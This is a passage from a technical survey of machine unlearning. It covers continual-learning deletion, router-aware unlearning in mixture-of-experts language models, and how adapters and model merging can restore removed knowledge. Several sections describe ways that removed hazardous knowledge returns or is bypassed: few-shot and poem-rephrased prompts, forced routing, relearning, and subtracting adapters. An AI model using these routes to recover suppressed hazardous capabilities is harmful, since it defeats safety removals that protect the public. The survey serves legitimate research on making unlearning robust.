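Many networks keep learning new tasks after release (continual learning), and this can undo a removal even without an attack. A surgical robot's network might train on one surgeon's movements this month and on another's the next. Each new task changes weights that earlier tasks had set, and the loss for the new task doesn't measure performance on the old ones. Performance on the old tasks can therefore collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

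### Why accidental forgetting is not removal

A developer who receives a deletion request could keep training the network on everything except the unwanted data, and rely on catastrophic forgetting to remove what it learned from that data. When Vahedifar and colleagues tested this, the result depended on chance. Their network recognised one of ten classes of photographs with 93.9% accuracy before they trained it further on the other nine. Over three runs, accuracy on the unwanted class then averaged 26.2%, with a standard deviation of 45.4, which is only possible if it was 0% in two runs and about 79% in the third.

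Individual pictures left even clearer traces. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the per-example membership test U-LiRA scored 92.9 before the extra training and 91.9 after it. A score of 50 would mean the test could not distinguish the network from a retrained one.

One likely reason is that a weight changes only if the new data produce a gradient for it. A weight that matters only for the deleted data gets almost no gradient, so the traces most specific to that data may last longest.

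### Deleting the second of five tasks

Suppose a network learns five tasks in order, and someone withdraws the data for task 2 after task 5. A model with a single weight $w$ is enough to show the difficulty. It uses the learning rule that Hu and colleagues analyse, which minimises the new task's loss plus a penalty for moving away from the previous weights:

$$w_t = \arg\min_w\; F_t(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

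Let the loss for each task be $\tfrac12(w-a)^2$, where $a$ is the value that suits that task best, and let $\lambda = 1$. Each task then moves the weight halfway from its old value towards $a$. With a starting weight of 0, the results are:

| | Task 1 ($a=4$) | Task 2 ($a=10$) | Task 3 ($a=2$) | Task 4 ($a=6$) | Task 5 ($a=4$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five tasks | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Without task 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 4 | 4 |

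The second row is the retrained reference. A developer who saved the weights after task 1 can start from them, but must repeat the training on tasks 3, 4 and 5, because each of those tasks started from weights that task 2 had shaped. This requires the data for all three tasks, and Hu and colleagues note that developers often cannot keep old data because of storage or privacy.

Reversing task 2's update does not help. Task 2 raised the weight by 4, and subtracting 4 from the final weight of 4.5 gives 0.5. This is much further from the correct value of 4 than the unchanged weight is, because training on the three later tasks had already undone seven eighths of the increase. The subtraction also raises the loss on task 5, which was meant to be kept, from 0.125 to 6.125.

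Interference in the other direction, where later learning brings back deleted knowledge, is harder to define. Suppose the developer deletes task 2 correctly, so that the weight is 4, and then a sixth task arrives that also has $a=10$. The weight rises to 7, higher than task 2 ever pushed it, but the retrained reference would change in the same way, so the network has learned something new. Deleted knowledge has returned only if the unlearned network regains it faster or more fully than the reference would. This probably happened when erased celebrities reappeared in an image generator after harmless further training.

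Continual learning adds ways for deleted knowledge to return. Many methods replay stored examples from old tasks, and if an unlearned example is left in that store, the network will learn it again. Other methods use distillation, which trains the new network with a frozen copy of the earlier one as its teacher. If that copy was made before the deletion, it can pass the knowledge back.

### Separate networks and combined updates

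The most direct solution is to avoid training the shared weights on data that someone may withdraw. Liu and colleagues did this in 2022 with CLPU-DER++, which keeps a separate network for each task whose data may be withdrawn and deletes that network on request. In the five-task example, task 3 would start from the weights left by task 1, so deleting task 2 would require no retraining. But tasks 3 to 5 could not build on anything learned from task 2.

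Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Gradient-based Framework for Task-agnostic Continual Learning-Unlearning*, object that this method can delete only whole tasks and needs more storage for every task that someone might withdraw. Their own method, UG-CLU, keeps everything in one network and can delete a class or a single example. They derive an update with four parts:

- a step that lowers the loss on retained data, using a small store of old examples
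- a step that lowers the loss on new data
- a step that raises the loss on data to be deleted
- a mask that selects the weights that matter much more to the request than to the retained data

For each request to learn or delete, UG-CLU first takes a trial step. It then trains the trial network briefly on the stored examples and moves the real weights part of the way towards the result. This weakens changes that would strongly affect retained knowledge. When a deletion request arrives, UG-CLU also removes the relevant examples from the store, so that replaying them can't teach the network the deleted material again.

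Huang and colleagues tested the method on ten classes of photographs. The classes arrived two at a time, with requests along the way to delete three of them, one at a time. The last column of the table shows how far the network's outputs are from those of the retrained reference, measured by KL divergence. UniCLUN is an earlier joint method that uses one teacher for learning and another for unlearning.

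| Method | Accuracy on kept classes | Accuracy on deleted classes | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training without deleted classes | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.24 |
| Replay and further training only | 89.0% | 20.2% | 1.72 |
| UniCLUN | 86.5% | 0.0% | 1.36 |
| UG-CLU | 92.3% | 0.0% | 1.02 |

UG-CLU did best of the three practical methods here, but zero accuracy on a deleted class is weak evidence of removal, because changing only the final layer can produce it. Its outputs were also about four times as far from the reference as the jointly trained network's. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the class comes back quickly after further training.

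### Four zones of weights

Learning with Unlearning (LwU), the method that Vahedifar and colleagues propose, stores no examples from earlier tasks. It uses the four groups of weights described earlier, which Vahedifar and colleagues call zones. When a deletion request arrives, the developer supplies the forget set and a small sample of retained data, and the method works as follows:

1. Sort the weights into the zones, reset those that only the forget set needs, and adjust the contested ones within a set distance of their old values.
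2. Repair the damage by training the network to match its own earlier predictions on the retained sample.
3. Train on the next task, keeping frozen the weights that only retained knowledge needs. The new task can use the spare weights and write over the ones that step 1 reset.

In step 2, the earlier network must not reintroduce the deleted class. Suppose the request is to delete cats, and the earlier network gives a picture probabilities of 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "fox". The method removes the 0.5 and rescales the rest to 0.6 and 0.4. Vahedifar and colleagues acknowledge that this removes only the label. The earlier network was trained on cats, and that training may still affect the relative probabilities it gives to "dog" and "fox".

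The method relies on catastrophic forgetting to finish the deletion, because training on later tasks overwrites the reset weights and may further weaken any remaining traces. Vahedifar and colleagues say that this is not guaranteed. Their network also forgot much that it was supposed to keep. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points when the network was given each picture's task, but by 52.4 points when it had to choose among all the classes.

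On all three datasets, only 0.06% of the weights served the forget set alone. About 90% were in the spare zone, but this figure depends heavily on the cutoffs, which the developer sets as quantiles of the scores. The division of the remaining 10% is more meaningful. Between 59% and 95% of those weights were contested, and only about 0.6% were specific to the forget set. Resetting only the forget-specific weights would have changed almost nothing in these networks.

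The table shows how well LwU deleted three kinds of data from a small network trained on CIFAR-100. A subclass is part of a class the network must keep, such as maples within trees. The accuracy figures are for the data to be deleted, so they should match those of the retrained reference.

| Method | Whole class | Subclass | Single pictures | U-LiRA on single pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 70.0% | 77.0% | 99.1% | 81.6 |
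| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 23.3% | 69.5% | 50.0 |
| Further training only | 35.0% | 72.0% | 98.1% | 81.1 |
| SalUn | 23.7% | 37.7% | 74.8% | 89.5 |
| LwU | 0.0% | 50.0% | 95.6% | 55.1 |

LwU matched the reference on whole classes but failed on subclasses. It did worse still in a larger network, ResNet-18, where it left 74.3% accuracy on the subclass, compared with 24.0% after retraining. Vahedifar and colleagues explain that a subclass depends on almost the same weights as the class around it, so the method can change little without affecting both. This seriously limits its use for removing concepts, because most concepts are closely related to something worth keeping.

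For single pictures, SalUn did better than LwU on accuracy but worse on U-LiRA. SalUn came within about 5 points of the reference's accuracy, but U-LiRA detected the deleted pictures more easily after SalUn than before any deletion. LwU was 26 points above the reference's accuracy, yet its U-LiRA score was almost ideal. Vahedifar and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the forget set is a poor measure of whether the network has forgotten.

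That conclusion is right about SalUn, but LwU's score looks too good. A very simple membership test would be to assume that a network trained on any picture it labels correctly. The LwU network labels 95.6% of the deleted pictures correctly and the retrained network labels 69.5% correctly, so this test would score about 63 on U-LiRA's scale, higher than the 55.1 U-LiRA reached. U-LiRA must therefore be missing available information. Vahedifar and colleagues trained only 16 shadow models, half of them on any given picture, which may be too few to estimate what to expect for each picture.

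All the methods failed on a new set of touch and movement recordings from 20 people operating a robot remotely, with every U-LiRA score at least 20 points from the ideal. Most deleted photographs in CIFAR resemble others that remain, whereas each person moves in a nearly unique way, so a network that recognises the deleted recordings has probably memorised them.

### Certified deletion in a sequence

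In the five-task example, it is possible to calculate the right correction without repeating any tasks. Task 2 raised the weight by 4, and each later task halved the effect, so the developer should subtract $4 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.5$. This gives exactly 4. Hu and colleagues extend the idea to many weights. If $H_i$ is the Hessian of task $i$'s loss, the correction for deleting task 2 is

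$$\left[\prod_{i=3}^{5} \lambda\,(H_i + \lambda I)^{-1}\right](w_1 - w_2)$$

In the example, each $H_i$ and $\lambda$ equal 1, so each factor is one half. In a real network, the curvature changes from place to place, so the correction leaves an error.

Their procedure has two stages at every time step. In the first, the network learns the new task. In the second, the developer corrects the weights for any deletion request and publishes a copy with Gaussian noise added. If $\gamma$ is a proved limit on the distance between the corrected weights and the retrained ones, the noise has standard deviation

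$$\sigma = \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon}$$

At $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this is about 4.8 times $\gamma$. The developer keeps a copy without noise for training on the next task, so the basic certificate covers only the published network. The internal copy may still hold deleted information. Hu and colleagues give a stronger version that covers the internal copy.

The simplest version makes no correction and relies on natural forgetting plus noise. Let $L$ be the largest possible gradient, $\mu$ the smallest curvature and $\rho = \lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$. If someone deletes task $s$ after the network has learned task $t$, and there are no other deletions, the remaining influence is at most

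$$\frac{L}{\lambda}\,\rho^{\,t-s}$$

The penalty $\lambda$ protects old tasks, but it also makes the influence of a deleted task fade more slowly. With $\mu = 1$, the limit on that influence after ten later tasks is about $0.001L$ at $\lambda = 1$ and $0.039L$ at $\lambda = 9$. After only one later task, the limit is lower with the stronger penalty, $0.1L$ compared with $0.5L$, because a strong penalty also keeps each task from changing the weights much.

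Hu and colleagues express this trade-off by splitting the final network's excess error into a part due to continual learning and a part due to unlearning. The value of $\lambda$ that is best for one part can be bad for the other. Their theorems give upper limits on the error, so they establish a conflict between the guarantees for these methods but don't prove that every possible method faces it.

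The formula also shows why natural forgetting cannot be relied on in deep networks. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, $\mu$ is negative and $\rho$ is greater than 1. With $\mu = -0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, for example, the limit doubles with every later task. The influence may still fade in practice, but the theory no longer guarantees this.

Hu and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-100, divided into 30 tasks. They used a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained only a new three-layer head with about 420,000 weights. With natural forgetting alone, the final distance from the retrained weights was 0.0835. Correcting the weights with an estimate of the curvature reduced it to 0.0087 and took 269 seconds, compared with 951 for retraining. But this needed 5.7 gigabytes of memory, nearly six times as much as natural forgetting. A simpler estimate, which keeps only the diagonal of each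 Hessian, needed 1.1 gigabytes and reduced the distance to 0.0094.

The error also depended on the order of requests. It was smallest when each request covered only tasks learned since the previous deletion. When requests included older tasks, the final error with the more detailed estimate was about twice as large, even though the deleted tasks were the same. To handle such requests, the developer must also keep each deleted task's weight change, which is itself derived from the deleted data. A variant that stores less discards these records after every request and relies on natural forgetting to remove older tasks, but its error was 0.0463.

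In another comparison, networks with the curvature correction stayed close to the accuracy of retrained networks, even after the certified amount of noise was added. This is encouraging, but the comparison used a small head on a frozen network, where the noise affects far fewer weights than it would in a full language model.

### Many requests, one set of weights

A network can also receive a series of deletion requests without learning anything new between them. Lee and colleagues studied this in image generators by erasing 12 styles or 12 objects one after another. After each request, they used classifiers to check whether the erased concepts were gone and whether the model could still generate 12 other styles and 8 other objects.

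Concept ablation, which trains the generator to treat the target as a broader concept, worked well for the first request. The erased concepts stayed erased as more requests followed, but after only a few, the generator was losing unrelated styles and objects. After 12, it no longer produced meaningful pictures. A newer method designed for erasing many concepts started out better but also broke down by the twelfth request. When the targets were celebrities, concept ablation failed after six requests.

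Erasing all the concepts together, starting from the original weights each time, preserved much more. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to drift, the distance between the current weights and the original ones. Drift grew rapidly when they erased concepts in sequence, but stayed nearly constant when they erased them together. If 12 erasures each move the weights by a distance of 1, the total drift is $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$ when their directions are unrelated and 12 when they all push in the same direction. Near a minimum, the damage grows roughly with the square of the distance, so it would be 12 times that of a single erasure in the first case and 144 times in the second.

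More training does not explain the difference. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues stopped each run once 99% of the pictures no longer showed the erased concepts. The table gives the number of training steps. Its last column adds up the steps from all the restarts, because a developer who starts again at every request has to run each one.

| Concepts erased | In sequence, total steps | Together, steps in this run | Together, total over all restarts |
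|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 400 | 700 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 1,300 | 700 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 1,300 | 3,500 |
| 6 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 5,600 |

After six concepts had been removed, both final networks were 2,100 training steps from the original, but the one whose concepts were removed one after another had drifted much further from it. Starting again from the original network for each request avoids this extra drift, but by the sixth request it had used more than two and a half times as much computation in total.

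Lee and colleagues reduced the drift either by penalising large updates or by changing only the weights predicted to affect the unlearning loss most. For practical use, they suggest combining the second method with their restriction on directions that affect similar concepts. Which weights are changed may matter less than how few are changed. In the language-model tests described earlier, changing a random 10% of the weights worked as well as changing a carefully selected 10%. Lee and colleagues do not report a comparison with randomly chosen weights.

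Keeping the weights close to the original is also risky. When Lee and colleagues moved the weights gradually from the original network to the unlearned one, the generator kept drawing the target concept almost perfectly for much of the way, then suddenly stopped. A later update that moves the weights slightly back toward the original could therefore restore an erased concept all at once.

There is less evidence for language models. In the BLADE experiments described earlier, BLADE could handle two removals in a row and PDU could not, but two are too few to show whether BLADE could handle 12. A developer can give each removal request its own adapter, so that successive removals do not keep changing the same weights.

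## What changes when the network chooses which modules to use?

In a mixture-of-experts network, unlearning can change the experts that hold the knowledge or change which experts the router chooses. If it changes only the router's choices, the model may stop answering questions about a subject while the knowledge remains in experts that the router no longer uses for those questions.

A mixture-of-experts layer processes one token at a time, as follows:

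1. The router gives every expert a score, which is the dot product of the token's activation $x$ with that expert's row of router weights, $\theta_j$.
2. It keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. It converts the kept scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
4. The layer outputs the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by its share.

If $S(x)$ is the set of chosen experts and $f_j$ is the calculation that expert $j$ performs, the output is

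$$y = \sum_{j \in S(x)} \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i \in S(x)} e^{s_i}}\, f_j(x), \qquad s_j = \theta_j \cdot x$$

The language model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 mixture-of-experts layers, each with 128 experts. For each token, it chooses 8 experts per layer, so it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights.

### Forgetting by rerouting

Suppose a layer has six experts and chooses two, and a question about viruses gives these scores:

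| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The layer uses experts 1 and 4, with shares of 0.62 and 0.38. If expert 4 holds the knowledge, training can reduce the unlearning loss either by changing expert 4 or by lowering its score to 0.8, so that expert 6 replaces it. In the second case, the model stops giving the answer, but expert 4 is unchanged.

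Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRIP* that training favours the second way, because one small matrix controls access to every expert in the layer. They found larger gradients for the router weights than for the expert weights. The routers in Qwen3-30B-A3B contain about 12.6 million weights in total, or 0.04% of the model.

*SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of changing only the routers, by applying gradient ascent to two smaller models on the WMDP benchmark. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to about chance, from 41.9% to 25.3% in Qwen1.5-MoE and from 38.0% to 23.8% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Every expert kept its original weights, so whatever knowledge the experts held was still there. But the general score also fell, from 59.8% to 29.8% in the first model and from 55.0% to 33.2% in the second, so the training had disrupted the routing for all subjects,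 not just the hazardous one.

Freezing the router does not prevent the shift. A router's scores depend on its input, which comes from earlier layers, and unlearning changes the experts in those layers. Zhuang and colleagues found that the choice of experts for the forget texts drifted steadily from the original, even with the routers frozen.

### Measuring the shift

The shift also affects text the model should still handle well, because the router applies the same weights to forget and retain inputs. If retained text reaches experts that never learned to process it, the model's general performance falls.

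Routing stability is the Jaccard similarity between the sets of experts chosen before and after unlearning, which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. It ranges from 0, when the sets share no experts, to 1, when they are identical. In the example, the layer chose experts 1 and 4 before unlearning and 1 and 6 after. One expert is in both sets and three are in at least one, so the stability is 1/3.

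Zhu and colleagues average this over all layers and a sample of retained texts. After gradient difference on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B had a stability of 0.21. Two sets of eight experts with that similarity have fewer than three experts in common. Because the measure uses only retained texts, a high value does not show that questions about the forgotten subject still reach their original experts.

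### Constraining the router

GRIP, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, limits how unlearning may change the router. For every retained input $x$, the change $\Delta\theta_j$ to expert $j$'s router weights must satisfy

$$\Delta\theta_j \cdot x = 0 \;\text{ if } j \in S(x), \qquad \Delta\theta_j \cdot x \le \min_{i \in S(x)} s_i - s_j \;\text{ otherwise}$$

The scores of the chosen experts must stay the same, and no other expert's score may overtake theirs. If the six scores above belonged to a retained text, the scores of experts 1 and 4 could not change, but expert 6's score could rise by up to 0.6. In practice the limit is slightly lower, to avoid ties.

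Enforcing this for the whole retain set would take too much computation, so GRIP enforces it on each training batch. It first removes the part of the update that would change the chosen experts' scores. It then samples other inputs at random and corrects the update wherever an unchosen expert would outscore a chosen one. The experts' own weights can change freely under any of the usual unlearning losses. Training takes 1.71 times as long as without the constraint.

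A faster version runs unlearning without the constraint and repairs the router once at the end. It uses least squares to find router weights that give the retained texts their original scores, given the activations that now reach each layer. This version takes 1.21 times as long as ordinary unlearning.

The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B with RMU, the loss that scrambles activations, on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. General knowledge is the MMLU score, which was about 70% before unlearning. The last column gives accuracy on the hazardous questions when the experimenters made the unlearned model use the experts the original router would have chosen.

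| Method | Hazardous questions | General knowledge | Routing stability | Hazardous, original routing forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 26% | 35% | 0.43 | 37% |
| RMU, router frozen | 26% | 32% | 0.57 | – |
| RMU with SEUF | 25% | 58% | 0.89 | 33% |
| RMU with GRIP | 24% | 65% | 0.96 | 27% |
| RMU with GRIP's final repair | 28% | 66% | 0.99 | – |

GRIP preserved much more general knowledge at about the same level of forgetting. With gradient difference, it raised the general score from 32% to 51%. On MUSE's news articles, the score for knowledge the model should keep rose from 14.2 to 40.5 with RMU, but only from 4.3 to 11.4 with gradient difference, so GRIP did not fix gradient difference there. With RMU, the membership-inference score on the same articles hardly changed, from −41.3 without GRIP to −42.8 with it. The ideal is zero, so both versions overshot, as gradient difference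 did on TOFU.

### Gone, or only out of reach?

The forced-routing test gives the most direct evidence of whether the knowledge is still in the experts. After RMU alone, forcing the network to use its original experts raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, so at least some of the apparent forgetting came from rerouting. With GRIP, the rise was 3 points, which Zhu and colleagues consider within the noise.

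An attacker may not need to control the router. When Zhu and colleagues added five worked examples to the prompt or rephrased the question as a poem, accuracy rose to 38% and 37% after RMU alone, and to 28% and 29% with GRIP.

These results support GRIP, but they do not establish that the knowledge is gone. Forcing the original routing restores the choice of experts but not the activations they originally received, so an expert could retain the knowledge and still not produce the right answer. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the forced test covers only questions whose routing had shifted, while the ordinary accuracy appears to cover all of them. Zhu and colleagues did not run a relearning test, which might recover more of the knowledge.

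The forced test also covered only the version of GRIP that constrains the router during training. The version that repairs the router afterward would probably do worse. Its experts come from an unconstrained run and the repair changes only the router, so they should retain as much hazardous knowledge as the experts after RMU alone. Accuracy still stays at 28% in normal use, which suggests that the repaired router sends many hazardous questions away from the experts that could answer them. This version is a reasonable way to preserve general performance, but there is little reason to trust it to remove hazardous knowledge.

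GRIP also doesn't restrict how the forget texts are routed, except through the router weights they share with retained texts. When Zhu and colleagues constrained the routing of the forget texts instead, the general-knowledge score was only 41%. Constraining both sets left accuracy on the hazardous questions at 31%. They do not report forced-routing results for either variant.

The original routing may not be the right target. The forget texts helped train the router, so a reference model retrained without them might send retained texts to different experts. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the forget set's influence on the router is small.

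### Changing one expert or several

Zhuang and colleagues' method, SEUF, addresses the same problem by changing only 0.06% of the model's weights. It finds the expert with the highest average score on the forget texts and updates only that expert and its router weights. An extra loss term trains the router to keep choosing that expert.

One expert is unlikely to hold all of a model's knowledge of a subject. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Zhuang and colleagues found that 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in each layer handled most of the tokens in the WMDP forget texts. The rise of 8 points under forced routing also suggests that SEUF leaves knowledge in other experts.

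When Zhu and colleagues separated the effects of the two design choices, updating all the experts instead of one helped only when the routing was stable. With SEUF's soft penalty on the router, updating them all lowered general knowledge from 58% to 47% and hardly reduced the recovery under forced routing (from 8 points to 7). With GRIP's strict constraint, it raised general knowledge from 60% to 65% and cut the recovery from 7 points to 3.

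Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, point to another cause of damage. An expert receives a gradient only from tokens that the router sends to it. If $p^f$ and $p^r$ are the shares of forget and retain tokens that reach an expert, and $g^f$ and $g^r$ are the average gradients from those tokens, the expert's gradient under gradient difference is

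$$-p^f g^f + \lambda\, p^r g^r$$

Suppose an expert handles 40% of the forget tokens but only 2% of the retain tokens. With $\lambda = 1$ and per-token gradients of similar size, the forget term affects this expert's weights 20 times as strongly as the retain term. Raising $\lambda$ to 20 would balance the two terms for this expert but would limit forgetting in experts that already process many retain tokens.

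The TRACE method updates only experts that handle an unusually large share of the forget tokens. It also gives more weight to retained tokens that reach those experts, so that their shares of forget and retained tokens become more equal. On the Harry Potter books, the reweighting made training about 5% slower.

The table shows their results on WMDP. Hazardous accuracy is the average of the biology and cybersecurity accuracies. ESFT, a method originally designed for fine-tuning, selects several experts in each layer.

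| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: hazardous | General | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: hazardous | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.9% | 59.5% | 49.0% | 56.7% |
| Gradient difference | 25.6% | 23.0% | 31.3% | 37.2% |
| SEUF | 26.1% | 49.2% | 28.3% | 45.5% |
| ESFT | 28.3% | 53.2% | 24.9% | 51.0% |
| TRACE, expert selection only | 26.6% | 57.3% | 24.9% | 53.4% |
| TRACE | 27.1% | 58.2% | 26.4% | 55.4% |

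Most of the improvement over gradient difference comes from selecting the experts, and the reweighting adds one or two points. The reweighting matters more on the Harry Potter books, where it raises the score for retained knowledge from 55.2 to 66.0. This is higher than the 62.5 before unlearning because the model also learned from the retain set.

TRACE changes the experts that originally handled the subject, so it is more likely to alter the knowledge itself than a method that changes only the router. But these scores were measured while the model chose its own experts after unlearning. Changes in one layer can still affect which experts the model uses in later layers, so we can't tell from the scores whether the knowledge is gone or bypassed. The forced-routing test would help distinguish the two here too.

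The studies also explain the loss of general performance differently. Zhuang and colleagues blame changes to experts that never held the target knowledge, Zhu and colleagues blame misrouting, and Xie and colleagues blame weak protection of the experts that matter most. All three may contribute, but misrouting cannot be the whole explanation, because freezing the router raised stability from 0.43 to 0.57 without improving general knowledge.

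### Fictional characters in LoRA experts

Experts can also be LoRA adapters attached to an ordinary model. In *From Facts to Personas*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached three adapters to each of two frozen language models and trained the adapters to imitate 15 fictional characters. They then tried to remove two of the characters, the comedian Alvy Singer and the tow truck Mater. Their router always uses all three experts and varies only how much each contributes, so it can never skip one.

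In the plain version, the experts were nearly interchangeable. Running the model with any one expert hardly changed its scores, so no single expert held a character. Changing the router and one expert, as SEUF does, barely removed the two characters.

RoleMoE separates the experts before any unlearning. The router receives the text and a learned vector for the requested character. One extra loss term encourages different characters to use different experts, and another discourages the experts from making similar changes to the model.

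With NPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers about the removed characters scored 3.4 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 6.7 for the plain version. Answers about the retained characters scored 25.7, compared with 23.3. But the same model scored 14.9 on the two removed characters before it was trained on any of the characters, so 3.4 is much lower than we would expect from a model that simply didn't know them. In one example, the unlearned model answers a question about New York in Alvy Singer's story with broken phrases such as "It's just nothing".

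Zeng and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with prompts designed to bring the characters back. After gradient ascent, the plain version's overlap rose from 0.02 to 8.25, while RoleMoE's stayed near zero. After RMU, RoleMoE's overlap did not rise either. But an automatic judge's score for how well the answers matched the character's identity rose from 0.69 to 2.42 out of 10, so some of the character may have returned.

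This test uses prompts, so it cannot show what remains in each expert. Zeng and colleagues ran the model with one expert at a time before unlearning, and repeating this afterwards would be more informative. Requesting a removed character while giving the router another character's vector would also help, since the removal may depend on the vector the router receives. In any case, the original model's frozen weights still contain whatever it learned about the characters.

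### If the router changes again

Knowledge that remains in an expert the router no longer chooses could return when a developer retrains the router, even on harmless text. In the six-expert example, expert 4's score after unlearning is 0.8, just below expert 6's 0.9, so a small change in the scores would make the router choose expert 4 again. Using three experts per token instead of two would have the same effect without any training. Router training often includes a term that spreads tokens evenly across the experts, which could also send text back to experts that unlearning had left idle.

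If a developer adds an expert but keeps the old scores and the number of chosen experts the same, the new expert can only displace existing experts in that layer. But its output changes what later layers receive, which could cause an expert there to be chosen again. The developer will also normally retrain the router to use the new expert, which may change the old scores.

None of the experiments described here retrained the router or added experts after unlearning, so the forced-routing test is the closest available measurement. A direct test would apply Deeb and Roger's relearning test by retraining only an unlearned model's router on some of the forgotten facts, then testing the model on the others.

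## What changes when modules are added, swapped or merged?

Attaching, detaching or replacing a module changes a network without any training, so it can restore a removed concept in seconds. Merging networks can also partly restore one, even unintentionally.

### Adapters that come off

A LoRA adapter adds the product $BA$ to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$. If $W_0$ is 4,096 × 4,096, $B$ might have 8 columns and $A$ 8 rows, so the adapter has 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as $W_0$. If unlearning changed only the adapter's weights, removing the adapter restores the original network.

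Some researchers present the ability to remove an added module as an advantage. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) insert a square matrix after the feed-forward part of selected blocks in a language model. The matrix starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and they then use a formula to adjust it so that it disrupts the model's activations on the texts to be forgotten. They object that changes to all the weights are hard to reverse, whereas removing this adapter restores each block's original computation. This helps a company that wants to correct a mistake, but it also means the method only suppresses the knowledge.

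LUMoE, a method described in *MLUBench* (2026), keeps the original network in use. When the system recognises that a prompt is about a removed subject, it merges an adapter into a copy of the network and answers with that copy. It sends all other prompts to the original network, including any that ask about a removed subject too indirectly for the system to recognise.

The developer can instead compute $W_0 + BA$ once, store the result and delete the adapter. In *TRACE* (2025), which covers image generators and is unrelated to the TRACE method for mixtures of experts, users can switch the erasing adapters on and off, or the developer can merge them into the weights. Merging removes the switch, but anyone who kept a copy of the adapter can subtract $BA$ to recover $W_0$.

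Swapping modules can undo unlearning, just as detaching an adapter can. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, removed hazardous knowledge from a language model by changing only feed-forward modules in layers 3 to 6. Putting the original modules back would restore the original network.

Removal is easier when the unwanted knowledge is in the adapter and the base network never trained on it. Detaching the adapter then removes the knowledge completely, along with everything else the adapter learned. To avoid losing the rest, *MAAT* (2026) edits the adapter and keeps the rest of the network frozen.

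### What merging does to a removal

Suppose several adapters or fine-tuned copies come from the same network, and $\Delta_t$ is the change that each makes to its weights. Merging adds a weighted sum of these changes to the original:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_t \lambda_t \Delta_t$$

With two sets of changes, $\lambda = 1$ adds them at full strength and $\lambda = \tfrac12$ averages them.

Averaging an unlearning adapter with unrelated adapters can reverse most of its effect. In a simplified example, a network chooses between a true answer with logit 6 and a false one with logit 0, so the true answer has a probability of 0.998. An unlearning adapter lowers the first logit by 6, which makes the two answers equally likely. If this adapter is averaged with one for legal documents that has no effect on the question, the shift is halved, so the logit is 3 and the true answer has a probability of 0.95. Averaging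 the unlearning adapter with nine unrelated ones would give a logit of 5.4 and a probability of 0.996.

Adding the adapters at full strength would keep the whole shift, but would also change the weights more and could damage other abilities. The example assumes the logit changes in proportion to the weights, which is only roughly true of real networks.

Averaging the unlearned network with the original also halves the shift, and people often merge models this way for other reasons. *Model Merging* (2026) describes it as a common way to recover general skills lost during fine-tuning. *MergeBench* (2025) reports that merged language models retain more of the original model's knowledge, especially when $\lambda$ is small. This is usually a benefit, but after unlearning, the original's knowledge includes what the developer wanted to remove.

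Some experimental evidence supports this dilution. In *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025) trained copies of one image classifier to use small corner patches that gave away each picture's class. One copy learned to use coloured patches and another grey noise. Each was over 98.5% accurate with its own kind of patch, but this ability faded quickly as the researchers mixed in the other copy's weights. When both copies had learned the same kind of patch, the ability survived. An unlearning effect that only one of the merged networks has may fade in the same way, though Hess and colleagues did not test unlearning.

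Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, asked why some adapters survive merging better than others. They trained a separate adapter for each of 824 questions that a small language model got wrong, and 639 of the adapters corrected the answer. They then merged each successful adapter with randomly chosen others and checked whether the corrected answer remained. Corrections survived more often when the original model had been close to the right answer. For the adapters that survived best, it made almost no difference which others they were merged with.

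The logit example suggests why. If the correct answer's logit starts 1 below its rival's and an adapter raises it by 3, half that increase is still enough to put it ahead. If it starts 5 below and the adapter raises it by 6, half the increase leaves it 2 short. Unlearning a fact that the model knows well also requires a large shift, so an unlearning adapter may work poorly after averaging.

Removal can also survive merging. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) merged three versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. One version had forgotten ships, one airplanes and one cats. The merged model had forgotten all three, but it also did worse on most other classes. One possible explanation is that unlearning had lowered the logit for each forgotten class more than necessary. If a logit starts at 6 and unlearning lowers it by 20, a merge that keeps half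 of that shift still leaves it at $-4$, a probability of about 0.02.

A removal should also persist after merging if every network in the merge has unlearned the same thing. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) merges two complementary unlearned models to better balance forgetting and retention.

### One adapter per request

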